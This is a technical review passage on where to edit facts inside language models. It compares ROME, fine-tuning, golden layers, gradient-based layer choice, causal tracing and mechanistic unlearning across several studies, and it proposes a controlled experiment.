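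An example from Benz and colleagues fits the idea that an edit can override information from other layers, including later ones. They decoded GPT-2 XL's hidden state into words at each layer as the model completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, a word associated with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top word at layer 24. The edit seems to have inserted a new answer early rather than replacing the old one where it normally appears. This is only one example, and fine-tuning might behave differently from ROME.

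Hase and colleagues acknowledge that, even on the override account, it is surprising that an edit works at so many depths, because later layers depend on receiving the right kind of information from earlier ones. Meng and colleagues considered the middle layers largely interchangeable. Both groups cite 2021 work by Zhao and colleagues, Meng and colleagues as evidence that changing the order of layers makes little difference, and Hase and colleagues as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both could be right if only neighboring layers are interchangeable.

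Fine-tuning may need less of an explanation than ROME does, because gradient descent adapts the trained weights to the frozen layers above them.

### One fixed layer for every fact

If the location of a fact doesn't determine where to edit it, one layer might work for nearly all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested this in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They edited each test fact at every layer and recorded which layer gave the highest reliability. They also found the single layer with the highest average reliability over all the facts. They call it a golden layer if it does about as well as choosing the best layer for each fact.

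Their main comparison used R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME, and never fine-tuning. The table gives reliability on four of the five datasets, first with the best layer for each fact and then with the best fixed layer:

| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiRecent | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0%, 99.9% | 100.0%, 98.7% | 99.7%, 98.9% | 89.0%, 82.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 96.9%, 96.7% | 100.0%, 99.95% | 99.0%, 97.9% | 100.0%, 99.1% |
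| Gemma3-12B | 100.0%, 97.6% | 100.0%, 100.0% | 99.9%, 97.9% | 93.0%, 85.4% |

The difference was statistically insignificant in five of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. It was usually small even when significant, and the clear exceptions were GPT-2 XL and Gemma on WikiBio, which has longer answers than the other datasets.

The best layer for each fact was chosen after every layer had been tried, so no method of locating facts could score higher on this metric. The gaps in the table are therefore the most that knowing each fact's location could improve on a good fixed layer, and most are less than three points.

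Under the position explanation, some layers are good places to edit any fact, so the gaps should be small. Small gaps are harder to explain if each fact has its own place in the model and must be edited there. In GPT-J, tracing placed many facts near the bottom and many others past the middle. If facts are similarly scattered in these models, editing a fixed layer should have failed for a large share of them. The localization explanation could still be right if the models stored nearly all facts in the same layers, but then there would be no reason to locate each fact separately.

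High reliability is a weak test, however, because many layers pass it. Paraphrase generalization leaves more room for a fact-specific choice to help, but Datta and colleagues chose each fact's best layer only by reliability. The best fixed layer also changes with the score. For zsRE, the best layers were:

| Model | Reliability | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19 | 17 | 47 |
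| LLaMA2-7B | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 18 | 40 | 11 |

In GPT-2 XL, specificity was highest at the last layer. ROME failed at the last layer of GPT-J, so the high specificity in GPT-2 XL may mean only that the edits had little effect. In Gemma, the best layer for generalization was 29 layers away from the best layer for specificity, so choosing the best layer for one can give poor results on the other.

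Datta and colleagues describe golden layers as depending on the model but largely not on the data. When they chose a layer on one dataset and tested it on another, reliability differed by only 1.8 points on average from when they used the same dataset for both, and it was sometimes higher. WikiBio was again an exception. For Gemma, reliability on WikiBio was 68.1% with the layer chosen on CounterFact and 85.2% with the layer chosen on WikiBio.

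### Choosing the layer from gradients

Trying every layer is expensive, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut called Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). For each of a sample of facts, they compute two gradients for the MLP weights of each layer. One is the gradient $g_{L,i}$ of the loss on the old answer, and the other is the gradient $g'_{L,i}$ of the loss on the new answer. They choose the layer where the two have the largest total dot product:

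$$L^* = \arg\max_L \sum_i g_{L,i} \cdot g'_{L,i}$$

The method excludes layers with extreme scores. Its calculation requires no edits and was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. Causal tracing was sometimes no faster than trying every layer.

Their justification starts from the size of the weight change that an edit needs. To first order, the smallest change that lowers the loss on the new answer by $\delta$ has length $\delta/\lVert g'_L\rVert$. The dot product can't exceed $\lVert g_L\rVert\,\lVert g'_L\rVert$. If $G$ is the length of the longest old-answer gradient at any layer, the necessary change is therefore at most

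$$\frac{\delta\,G}{g_L \cdot g'_L}$$

A high score guarantees that a small change is enough, which should help preserve other facts. But this doesn't justify including the old answer, because $\lVert g'_L\rVert$ alone determines the necessary change exactly. Datta and colleagues tested a version that used only the new answer's gradient on WikiBio. It performed identically to the full version in LLaMA2 and Gemma but much worse in GPT-2 XL, with 40.6% reliability compared with 74.8%. The derivation doesn't explain why the old answer helped in GPT-2 XL.

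Datta and colleagues also suggest that choosing layers that respond strongly to the old answer helps the model unlearn it. But when the dot product of the two gradients is positive, a gradient step that makes Glasgow more probable also makes Ankara more probable, perhaps because both are cities. A high LGA score is therefore weak evidence that the layer stores the old fact or is a good place to remove it.

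### Gradients, tracing and random layers

On zsRE with R-ROME, Datta and colleagues compared LGA with causal tracing and with the average of three randomly chosen layers:

| Model | Layer chosen by | Reliability | Paraphrase generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LGA | 98.5% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Tracing | 96.7% | 74.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 85.4% | 59.2% | 97.0% |
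| LLaMA2-7B | LGA | 96.3% | 89.9% | 99.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Tracing | 95.9% | 88.6% | 99.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Random | 95.8% | 81.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | LGA | 95.4% | 88.0% | 77.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Tracing | 85.8% | 70.4% | 94.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 82.0% | 76.9% | 79.9% |

LGA had the best reliability and generalization in all three models. But in Gemma its specificity was 17 points lower than tracing's, so its better generalization came with more side effects. In LLaMA2, the choice of layer barely affected reliability.

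The comparison with random layers is weak because it averages only three layers, so one bad layer, such as the last, could lower the average a lot. Gradients also don't guarantee a good choice of layer. SaLEM, an older method that considers only the new answer's gradient, had 69.1% reliability on GPT-2 XL, well below the random average.

It is unclear whether LGA helps with fine-tuning. In these experiments, Datta and colleagues used R-ROME, ROME and EMMET, which all compute the final weight update by a formula. The best layers for fine-tuning and for ROME differed in Meng's sweeps of GPT-2 XL, so a golden layer for one method may not be golden for another. However, LGA's derivation assumes a step along the gradient, which describes fine-tuning better than it describes ROME. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same facts at every layer and compare the results with the LGA scores.

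### The case for tracing as a rough guide

Causal tracing still has some use despite these results. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to MLP states at the subject's last token, where ROME's edits work better than at other tokens. They add that a fact-by-fact regression would be a stronger test of this benefit too.

The GPT-J results also don't contradict Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLP modules are interchangeable, since that conjecture doesn't imply a different best layer for each fact. Tracing averaged over facts could still identify a good region to train. Datta and colleagues' zsRE results offer some support for this. They used tracing to pick one layer per model, and training that layer generalized better than training random ones in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2, though not in Gemma.

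Tracing has had a similar role in editing models that process both images and text. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue that edits often fail to carry over to related questions because they change the wrong layers. They tested this with an editor that trains a second network to compute weight changes, so this experiment didn't use ordinary fine-tuning either.

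| Layers edited | Reliability | Paraphrase generalization | Related questions answered correctly | Unrelated questions about the same image unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8% | 93.1% | 70.9% | 19.8% |
| Chosen by tracing | 95.2% | 93.3% | 75.0% | 17.4% |
| Chosen for each edit by a faster method | 96.0% | 91.1% | 76.3% | 19.7% |

Tracing improved reliability and paraphrase generalization by less than half a point over simply editing the last three layers. It gained four points on related questions but lost more than two on preserving unrelated answers. (The paper labels the model as Gemma3, but the scores for the last three layers match its results for another model, InternVL3.5, so it is unclear which one this experiment used.)

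The faster method chooses layers separately for each edit. Within the upper half of the model, it measures how much each MLP module raises the log-probability of the new answer and keeps the modules that raise it most. It therefore selects layers by how much they already favor the new answer, not by whether they store the old one. It outperformed tracing by 1.2 points on related questions.

Gu and colleagues did not compare these choices with a well-chosen fixed set of layers, such as three in the middle of the model. The last layers are a poor baseline for related questions because few or no attention modules come after them to carry a change to other tokens. A better fixed set might have matched the gains from both tracing and the faster method.

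## Experiments that compare chosen locations with random or mechanism-based ones

Hase and colleagues showed that locating a fact barely helps predict where an edit to it will work. A successful edit at a chosen location could still be evidence that the location matters, but only if edits elsewhere tend to fail. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, checked whether they do by searching for the best possible edit at a chosen location and then at random ones.

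### The best edit at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness instead of single facts. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads (the parallel units of an attention module). The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by refusing to answer.

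The experiment started from an existing method called inference-time intervention. This method trains a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell true answers from false ones using the output of one attention head. It then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to each head's output while the model generates text. With this method, the choice of heads seemed to matter a great deal. The selected heads clearly beat 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

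But ITI computes its vectors from the same activations as its probes. A head with a poor probe may therefore also get a noisy vector, and the edit could fail there even if a better vector would have worked. To rule this out, Wang and Veitch trained the edit at each location. If $o$ is the combined output of a layer's heads and $W$ is the attention output matrix, the edit adds

$$(a \cdot o)\,W b$$

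to the running representation. Training sets both vectors. The vector $a$ determines how strongly the edit acts on a given text, and $b$ determines what it writes. The entries of $b$ are zero for all heads outside the chosen set. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)/\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)/\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

where $y_i^+$ is the true answer to question $x_i$, $y_i^-$ is a false one, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the edited one. The loss is lowest when the odds of the true answer over the false one have risen by a fixed margin, so every location has the same target.

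Training the edit at all heads gave far better results than ITI. The 16 probed heads did about as well as all the heads, but random sets of 16 were often just as good, so this result is not strong evidence that the probed heads encode truthfulness. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them matched the edit to all heads, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

The restriction is loose because it applies only to what the edit writes. The vector $a$ reads the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and it accounts for 4,096 of the 4,224 values that a single-head edit trains. The random sets have as many heads as the probed set, but not necessarily as many trainable values. Sixteen heads in one layer have 6,144, while 16 heads in 16 different layers have 67,584. Smaller sets also worked better with higher learning rates, 20 times higher for one head than for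 all heads. This fits the earlier estimate that when fewer weights are trained, they have to move further.

### What carries over to facts

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that a location encodes the behavior. Their argument has three premises:

- Success at one place is evidence only to the extent that editing other places would fail.
- A fair comparison uses the best edit at each place, since a poor edit can fail for reasons unrelated to the location.
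- A location is special only if it does better than a random one.

The strength of a successful edit as evidence is the probability of success if the behavior is stored at the edited location, divided by the probability of success if it isn't. For sets of 16 heads, this ratio seems to be close to 1. For single heads, edits at random locations succeeded 5 times out of 24, so the ratio could be as high as 4.8. A successful single-head edit could therefore be modest evidence that the head has a special role. Wang and Veitch reject even that, because several separate heads worked equally well, so none of them can be the one place that controls truthfulness.

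The probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which are based on the probabilities of fixed answers rather than on the text the model writes. This exception matters for fact editing because Meng's tests on CounterFact also compare the probabilities of two fixed answers.

The logic also applies to facts, but the success rate may differ. Truthfulness is a broad behavior, and the same change may improve the answers to many different questions. An edit to a fact about Gazi University must leave facts about TRT Haber unchanged, which could be much harder at a random location. For reliability, Yang and colleagues have shown that nearly any location can learn the edit, but a test of paraphrases and neighbors could still reveal differences. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) raises the reverse concern, that patterns found with facts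 may not hold for other kinds of learning.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives further evidence that an edited model can produce the new answer while retaining most of the information about the old one. It analyzed edits to one layer or a few adjacent ones and found that they amplify a signal that later attention modules then focus on, while the MLP modules continue to encode the old fact. Blocking the amplified signal before editing cut the success rate from 98% to 38%.

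### Training the MLPs that look up a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that better localization helps. They distinguish the MLP modules that look up a fact from the later components that extract it and turn it into an answer. Tracing methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to find the extraction components. If training changes only those, the old fact is still available through other routes in the model.

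The experiments used fine-tuning to edit facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset contains 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or American football. One task gave 16 or 64 athletes a different sport from the same three, and another reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. The experiments also edited 16 or 64 CounterFact facts, either together or in a sequence of four groups of 16.

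To find the lookup modules for sports, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden state after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they trained the MLPs in those layers. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write the answer directly into the output, then the MLPs that affect the answer most through those components.

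Guo and colleagues compared the lookup modules with components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing), random components and random MLPs. They gave the traced, lookup and random sets the same number of weights. They also trained all MLPs and the whole model, which are much larger sets. Even the lookup set for 16 CounterFact edits contained 1.13 billion weights, about 19 times as many as one down-projection of Llama-3-8B.

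### Ordinary scores were nearly equal

On the prompts used for training, all the sets did about equally well. Guo and colleagues' search for a learning rate shows this in more detail. These are the results for 16 CounterFact edits in Gemma-7B, with accuracy on the new answers first and accuracy on other facts second:

| Learning rate | Lookup MLPs | Causal tracing | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
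| 0.000002 | 96.1%, 86.9% | 92.1%, 84.9% | 100.0%, 98.2% |
| 0.000005 | 99.9%, 98.0% | 100.0%, 98.2% | 100.0%, 98.8% |
| 0.00001 | 100.0%, 97.5% | 100.0%, 98.4% | 100.0%, 89.2% |
| 0.00002 | 100.0%, 95.0% | 100.0%, 96.1% | 99.8%, 80.7% |
| 0.00005 | 100.0%, 82.2% | 100.0%, 84.6% | 71.0%, 9.2% |
| 0.0001 | 100.0%, 69.8% | 99.9%, 69.7% | 55.7%, 9.4% |

At the highest learning rate, the two restricted sets preserved almost exactly the same share of other facts despite containing different components, while training all the weights destroyed nearly all of those facts. This is good evidence for the capacity explanation, since the result depended on the size of the set and not on its location. But at a rate of 0.000005, training all the weights was at least as good as training either restricted set. Restriction reduced the damage from a high learning rate but didn't improve the best result.

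The comparison also strengthens the suspicion that Yang and colleagues used too high a learning rate in their full fine-tuning runs. It can't confirm this, because Guo and colleagues edited only 16 facts here and also included other facts and ordinary text in their loss, which probably prevented much of the damage.

### The advantage appeared in harder tests

Editing the lookup modules had the clearest advantage when the model had to answer in a different format. Guo and colleagues turned each fact into a multiple-choice question, with examples of other questions answered correctly. After they changed the sports of individual athletes, the model with edited lookup modules gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited with the other methods in their main comparison. On CounterFact, editing these modules also gave better results on multiple-choice questions and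 usually on paraphrases, with slightly fewer changes to neighboring facts. When they changed every athlete in a sport to golf, however, most sets of modules performed about the same.

They give exact figures for a related task, in which the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player without learning a new answer:

| Weights trained | Still answers basketball | Other athletes correct | Answers basketball in multiple choice | MMLU |
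|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The lookup set beat the traced components by a very large margin, but it beat training the whole model by only 9 points. Side effects on MMLU were small in all cases. The random set is not a useful control because training it never made the model forget the facts. Guo and colleagues tuned learning rates only for the lookup set, causal tracing and the whole model, and used the causal tracing rate for the random set.

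Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts could return. After editing facts about individual athletes, they retrained the model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Models edited at traced components recovered as much as 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for the lookup set. But they describe the results of training the whole model, all MLPs or random sets as competitive with the lookup set. On CounterFact, no set recovered more than 7%, so the test could not distinguish them.

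The relearning results suggest that the traced components were bad places to edit, but they are much weaker evidence that the lookup modules were uniquely good ones.

### Did training strength or depth cause the advantage?

Methods that train the same number of weights can still differ in other training settings. For the athlete edits, the learning rate for the lookup set was never higher than for causal tracing, so a higher learning rate can't explain the lookup set's advantage. But Guo and colleagues also tuned how heavily the loss weighted the new answers relative to the text used to protect other knowledge. This relative weighting was 50 times higher for the lookup set than for causal tracing in Gemma-7B. It was also higher in Llama-3-8B, but lower in Gemma-2-9B.

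A separate experiment set selected individual weights to zero instead of fine-tuning them. With equal numbers of zeroed weights, the lookup modules still did better in multiple choice, but there was no significant difference for CounterFact paraphrases or neighbors. The number of changed weights is therefore unlikely to explain the multiple-choice result. The experiment does not control for the size of the change, because zeroing a large weight changes more than zeroing a small one.

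Depth is a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues found that edits to layers 3 to 8 generalized best to paraphrases, including in Llama-3-8B, where the lookup modules for sports are in layers 2 to 8. A multiple-choice question about an athlete still contains the athlete's name, so an edit that acts at the name should also work in that format. The position explanation therefore predicts much the same advantage, whether or not those modules stored the old fact.

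Guo and colleagues support their interpretation by probing the edited models. The old sport remained readable in early layers after most edits, but much less so after edits to the lookup set. This is partly a result of the design, because training only late layers leaves the hidden states below them unchanged. The probes explain why relearning was easy in the late-layer models, since retraining only had to reconnect the old information to the output.

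A direct test of the localization explanation must vary the location from fact to fact. *HiEdit* (2026) did this with an editor that trains a second network to compute weight changes and chooses layers separately for each edit. In Llama-3-8B, the chosen layers outperformed the same number of randomly chosen layers, mainly in specificity and in retaining earlier edits. The editor tended to choose layers 20 and 24 for facts about music and layers 14 and 15 for facts about diseases.

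The random comparison can't show that each fact needed its own layers, because a good fixed set might also beat random ones. Datta and colleagues found that one fixed layer came close to the best choice for each fact when judged by reliability alone. The preference by topic comes from 32 examples and from an editor trained to choose layers, so it may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whether an edit stays where it was made

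Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether an edit is contained in the weights that the editor changed. If it is, later training of other weights should leave it intact. They used AlphaEdit, a closed-form method, to edit CounterFact facts in Llama 2, then fine-tuned the model on commonsense questions. They trained only the edited layers in one version and only the remaining layers in another.

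| Later training | Reliability, 100 edits | Reliability, 1,000 edits | Specificity, 1,000 edits | Commonsense score, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 100.0% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Edited layers only | 66.0% | 57.8% | 79.5% | 65.4% |
| Other layers only | 72.0% | 60.3% | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| All layers | 98.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

Freezing the edited layers did not protect the edits. With 1,000 edits, training only the other layers reduced reliability from 100% to 60.3%. Reliability here is Meng's lenient test, which the unedited model already passes 20% of the time.

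An edit depends partly on the weights outside the edited matrix, so later training of other layers can break it. Training lower layers can change the keys that reach the matrix, and training higher layers can change how the model uses its output.

Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training either group of layers erases more edits than training all of them. This is doubtful because their reliability figures for all layers, 98.0% and 90.55% before rounding, are identical to those in their main results for GPT-2 XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. For Llama 2 with the same editor and dataset, reliability in the main results ranges from 48% to 66% after 100 edits and from 48.6% to 56.9% after 1,000. If the Llama 2 figures are the right ones, training all layers erased at least as many edits as training only some.

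Edit survival also varied greatly between models. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on zsRE, full fine-tuning on the commonsense questions barely changed reliability in GPT-J (from 99.3% to 99.0%) but reduced it from 93.2% to 24.4% in Llama 2. These results also don't directly apply to fine-tuned edits. AlphaEdit writes its changes into directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite those directions especially easily.

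### Which layers multi-step inferences need

A model that learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo should also be able to say that people in his city speak Japanese. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested which layers have to learn the new fact for the model to make such inferences.

The experiments used two kinds of inference. In the John Doe example, the model needs the new fact first, then facts it had already learned. The other kind reverses this order. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, the model has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple, so it must recall the temple's location before using the new fact.

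They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, while freezing either the first 24 layers or the last eight. The score is the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is best:

| Frozen layers | New fact comes first: fact | New fact comes first: inference | New fact comes last: fact | New fact comes last: inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
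| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly whichever layers were trained, but its inferences from them depended on the depth of those layers. If only late layers store the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model retrieves the city too late to retrieve its language. If only early layers store the name of Tokyo's mayor, those layers have already run by the time the model identifies Tokyo as the temple's location.

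The trained sets differ in size, since freezing the first 24 layers leaves only eight to train. Size can't explain the results, because the last eight layers did better than the first 24 on one kind of inference and much worse on the other. The localization explanation doesn't apply either, because the facts were new and the model had no old answer stored. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence for the position explanation, and it also indicates that the best position depends on how the model will use the fact.

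Feng and colleagues recommend editing facts at every depth, which would support both kinds of inference. But when the new fact came last, training only the late layers gave a better rank than training all of them (0.50 compared with 1.80). They found that these inferences often worked only at certain learning rates, and they did not measure damage to similar facts.

A weight-transfer experiment in the same paper shows that a model can learn to draw an inference separately from the facts that it uses. Feng and colleagues invented a rule that linked cities to animals. They trained a model on people's cities and then on the animals that followed from them. They added the weight change from the second stage to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. This improved the average rank of the correct animals for the new cities from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control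 that transferred the weight change from training on the animals alone, the rank was 8.38. An edit in the right place can therefore use skills stored in other weights.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, transferred weights differently to find out how a model retrieves a fact after full fine-tuning. They trained four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. They then ran each original model, switching to its fine-tuned weights at selected tokens.

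Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored the performance of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere else gave almost no correct answers. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough. At the last token, the attention output matrix and the MLP modules in the top quarter of the layers accounted for most of the effect in Gemma and Llama 3.

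Full fine-tuning thus seems to teach a fact along two partly redundant routes, one that starts at the name and one that retrieves the fact just before the answer. Training a single layer may strengthen only one of them, which could explain why full fine-tuning generalized better to paraphrases in all of Yang's comparisons. Nief and colleagues got similar results when the new facts overwrote existing ones, so the routes probably don't depend much on where the old fact was stored. But they did not train restricted sets of weights, and they tested only direct recall.

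### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares locations while keeping the number of weights, the size of the weight change and the edit success equal. Keeping all three equal is hard because a location with a smaller gradient needs a larger weight change to reach the same edit success. For example, if the gradient in layer 5 is twice as large as in layer 22, an edit to layer 22 needs a weight change twice as large.

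Researchers could address this by training each location several times, with different limits on the length of the change. They could then compare side effects between runs with equal success and between runs with changes of equal length. If a location does better only at equal success, it may need a smaller change, but if it does better in both comparisons, length can't explain its advantage. They should also record how far the change moves the layer's output on ordinary text, because the same change in weights can have different effects at different depths.

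In Llama-3-8B, every set could be the size of one down-projection:

| Set of 58.7 million weights | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| The down-projection of an early, a middle or a late layer | Measures the effect of depth |
| A random third of all MLP weights in one of those layers | Keeps the depth but removes the choice of matrix |
| Random weights from the down-projections of all 32 layers | Keeps the type of matrix but removes the choice of depth |
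| The highest-scoring weights within the lookup MLPs | Tests whether a mechanism-based choice adds anything |

As in Zhang and colleagues' test of selection rules, each set should have its own learning rate, chosen on facts that are not in the final test.

To separate the effect of where a fact is stored from the effect of a layer's position, the experiment needs two groups of facts that the model appears to look up at different depths. Researchers would train both groups at both depths. Each group should do better at its own depth if storage matters, while both should do better at the same depth if position matters. A third group of invented facts would show whether a location works equally well when the model has no old answer to replace.

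*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) compared layers at different depths in a study of reasoning. It copied a block of layers from a reasoning-trained model into a matching one, keeping the number of layers fixed and moving the block's starting point two layers at a time. Applying this method to a model fine-tuned on new facts would take little compute, because it requires no retraining for each location. But training would have changed some of the copied blocks more than others, so the method could complement the matched experiment without replacing it.

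Reliability would reveal little on its own, so the main outcomes should be performance on ordinary rewordings, multiple-choice questions, both kinds of two-step inference, neighboring facts, and other facts about the same subject, as well as whether the old answer returns after retraining.

Every location should also be tested on the same facts, because some facts generalize better than others after training. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that a linear readout from the model before training predicts this better than whether the model can recall the fact. With 1,000 facts and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two locations is about 2.2 percentage points if the results are independent, and smaller if the same facts tend to succeed at both. Each random baseline also needs many draws, because a chosen set that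 is no better than a random one still has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 sets in a baseline of 19 draws.
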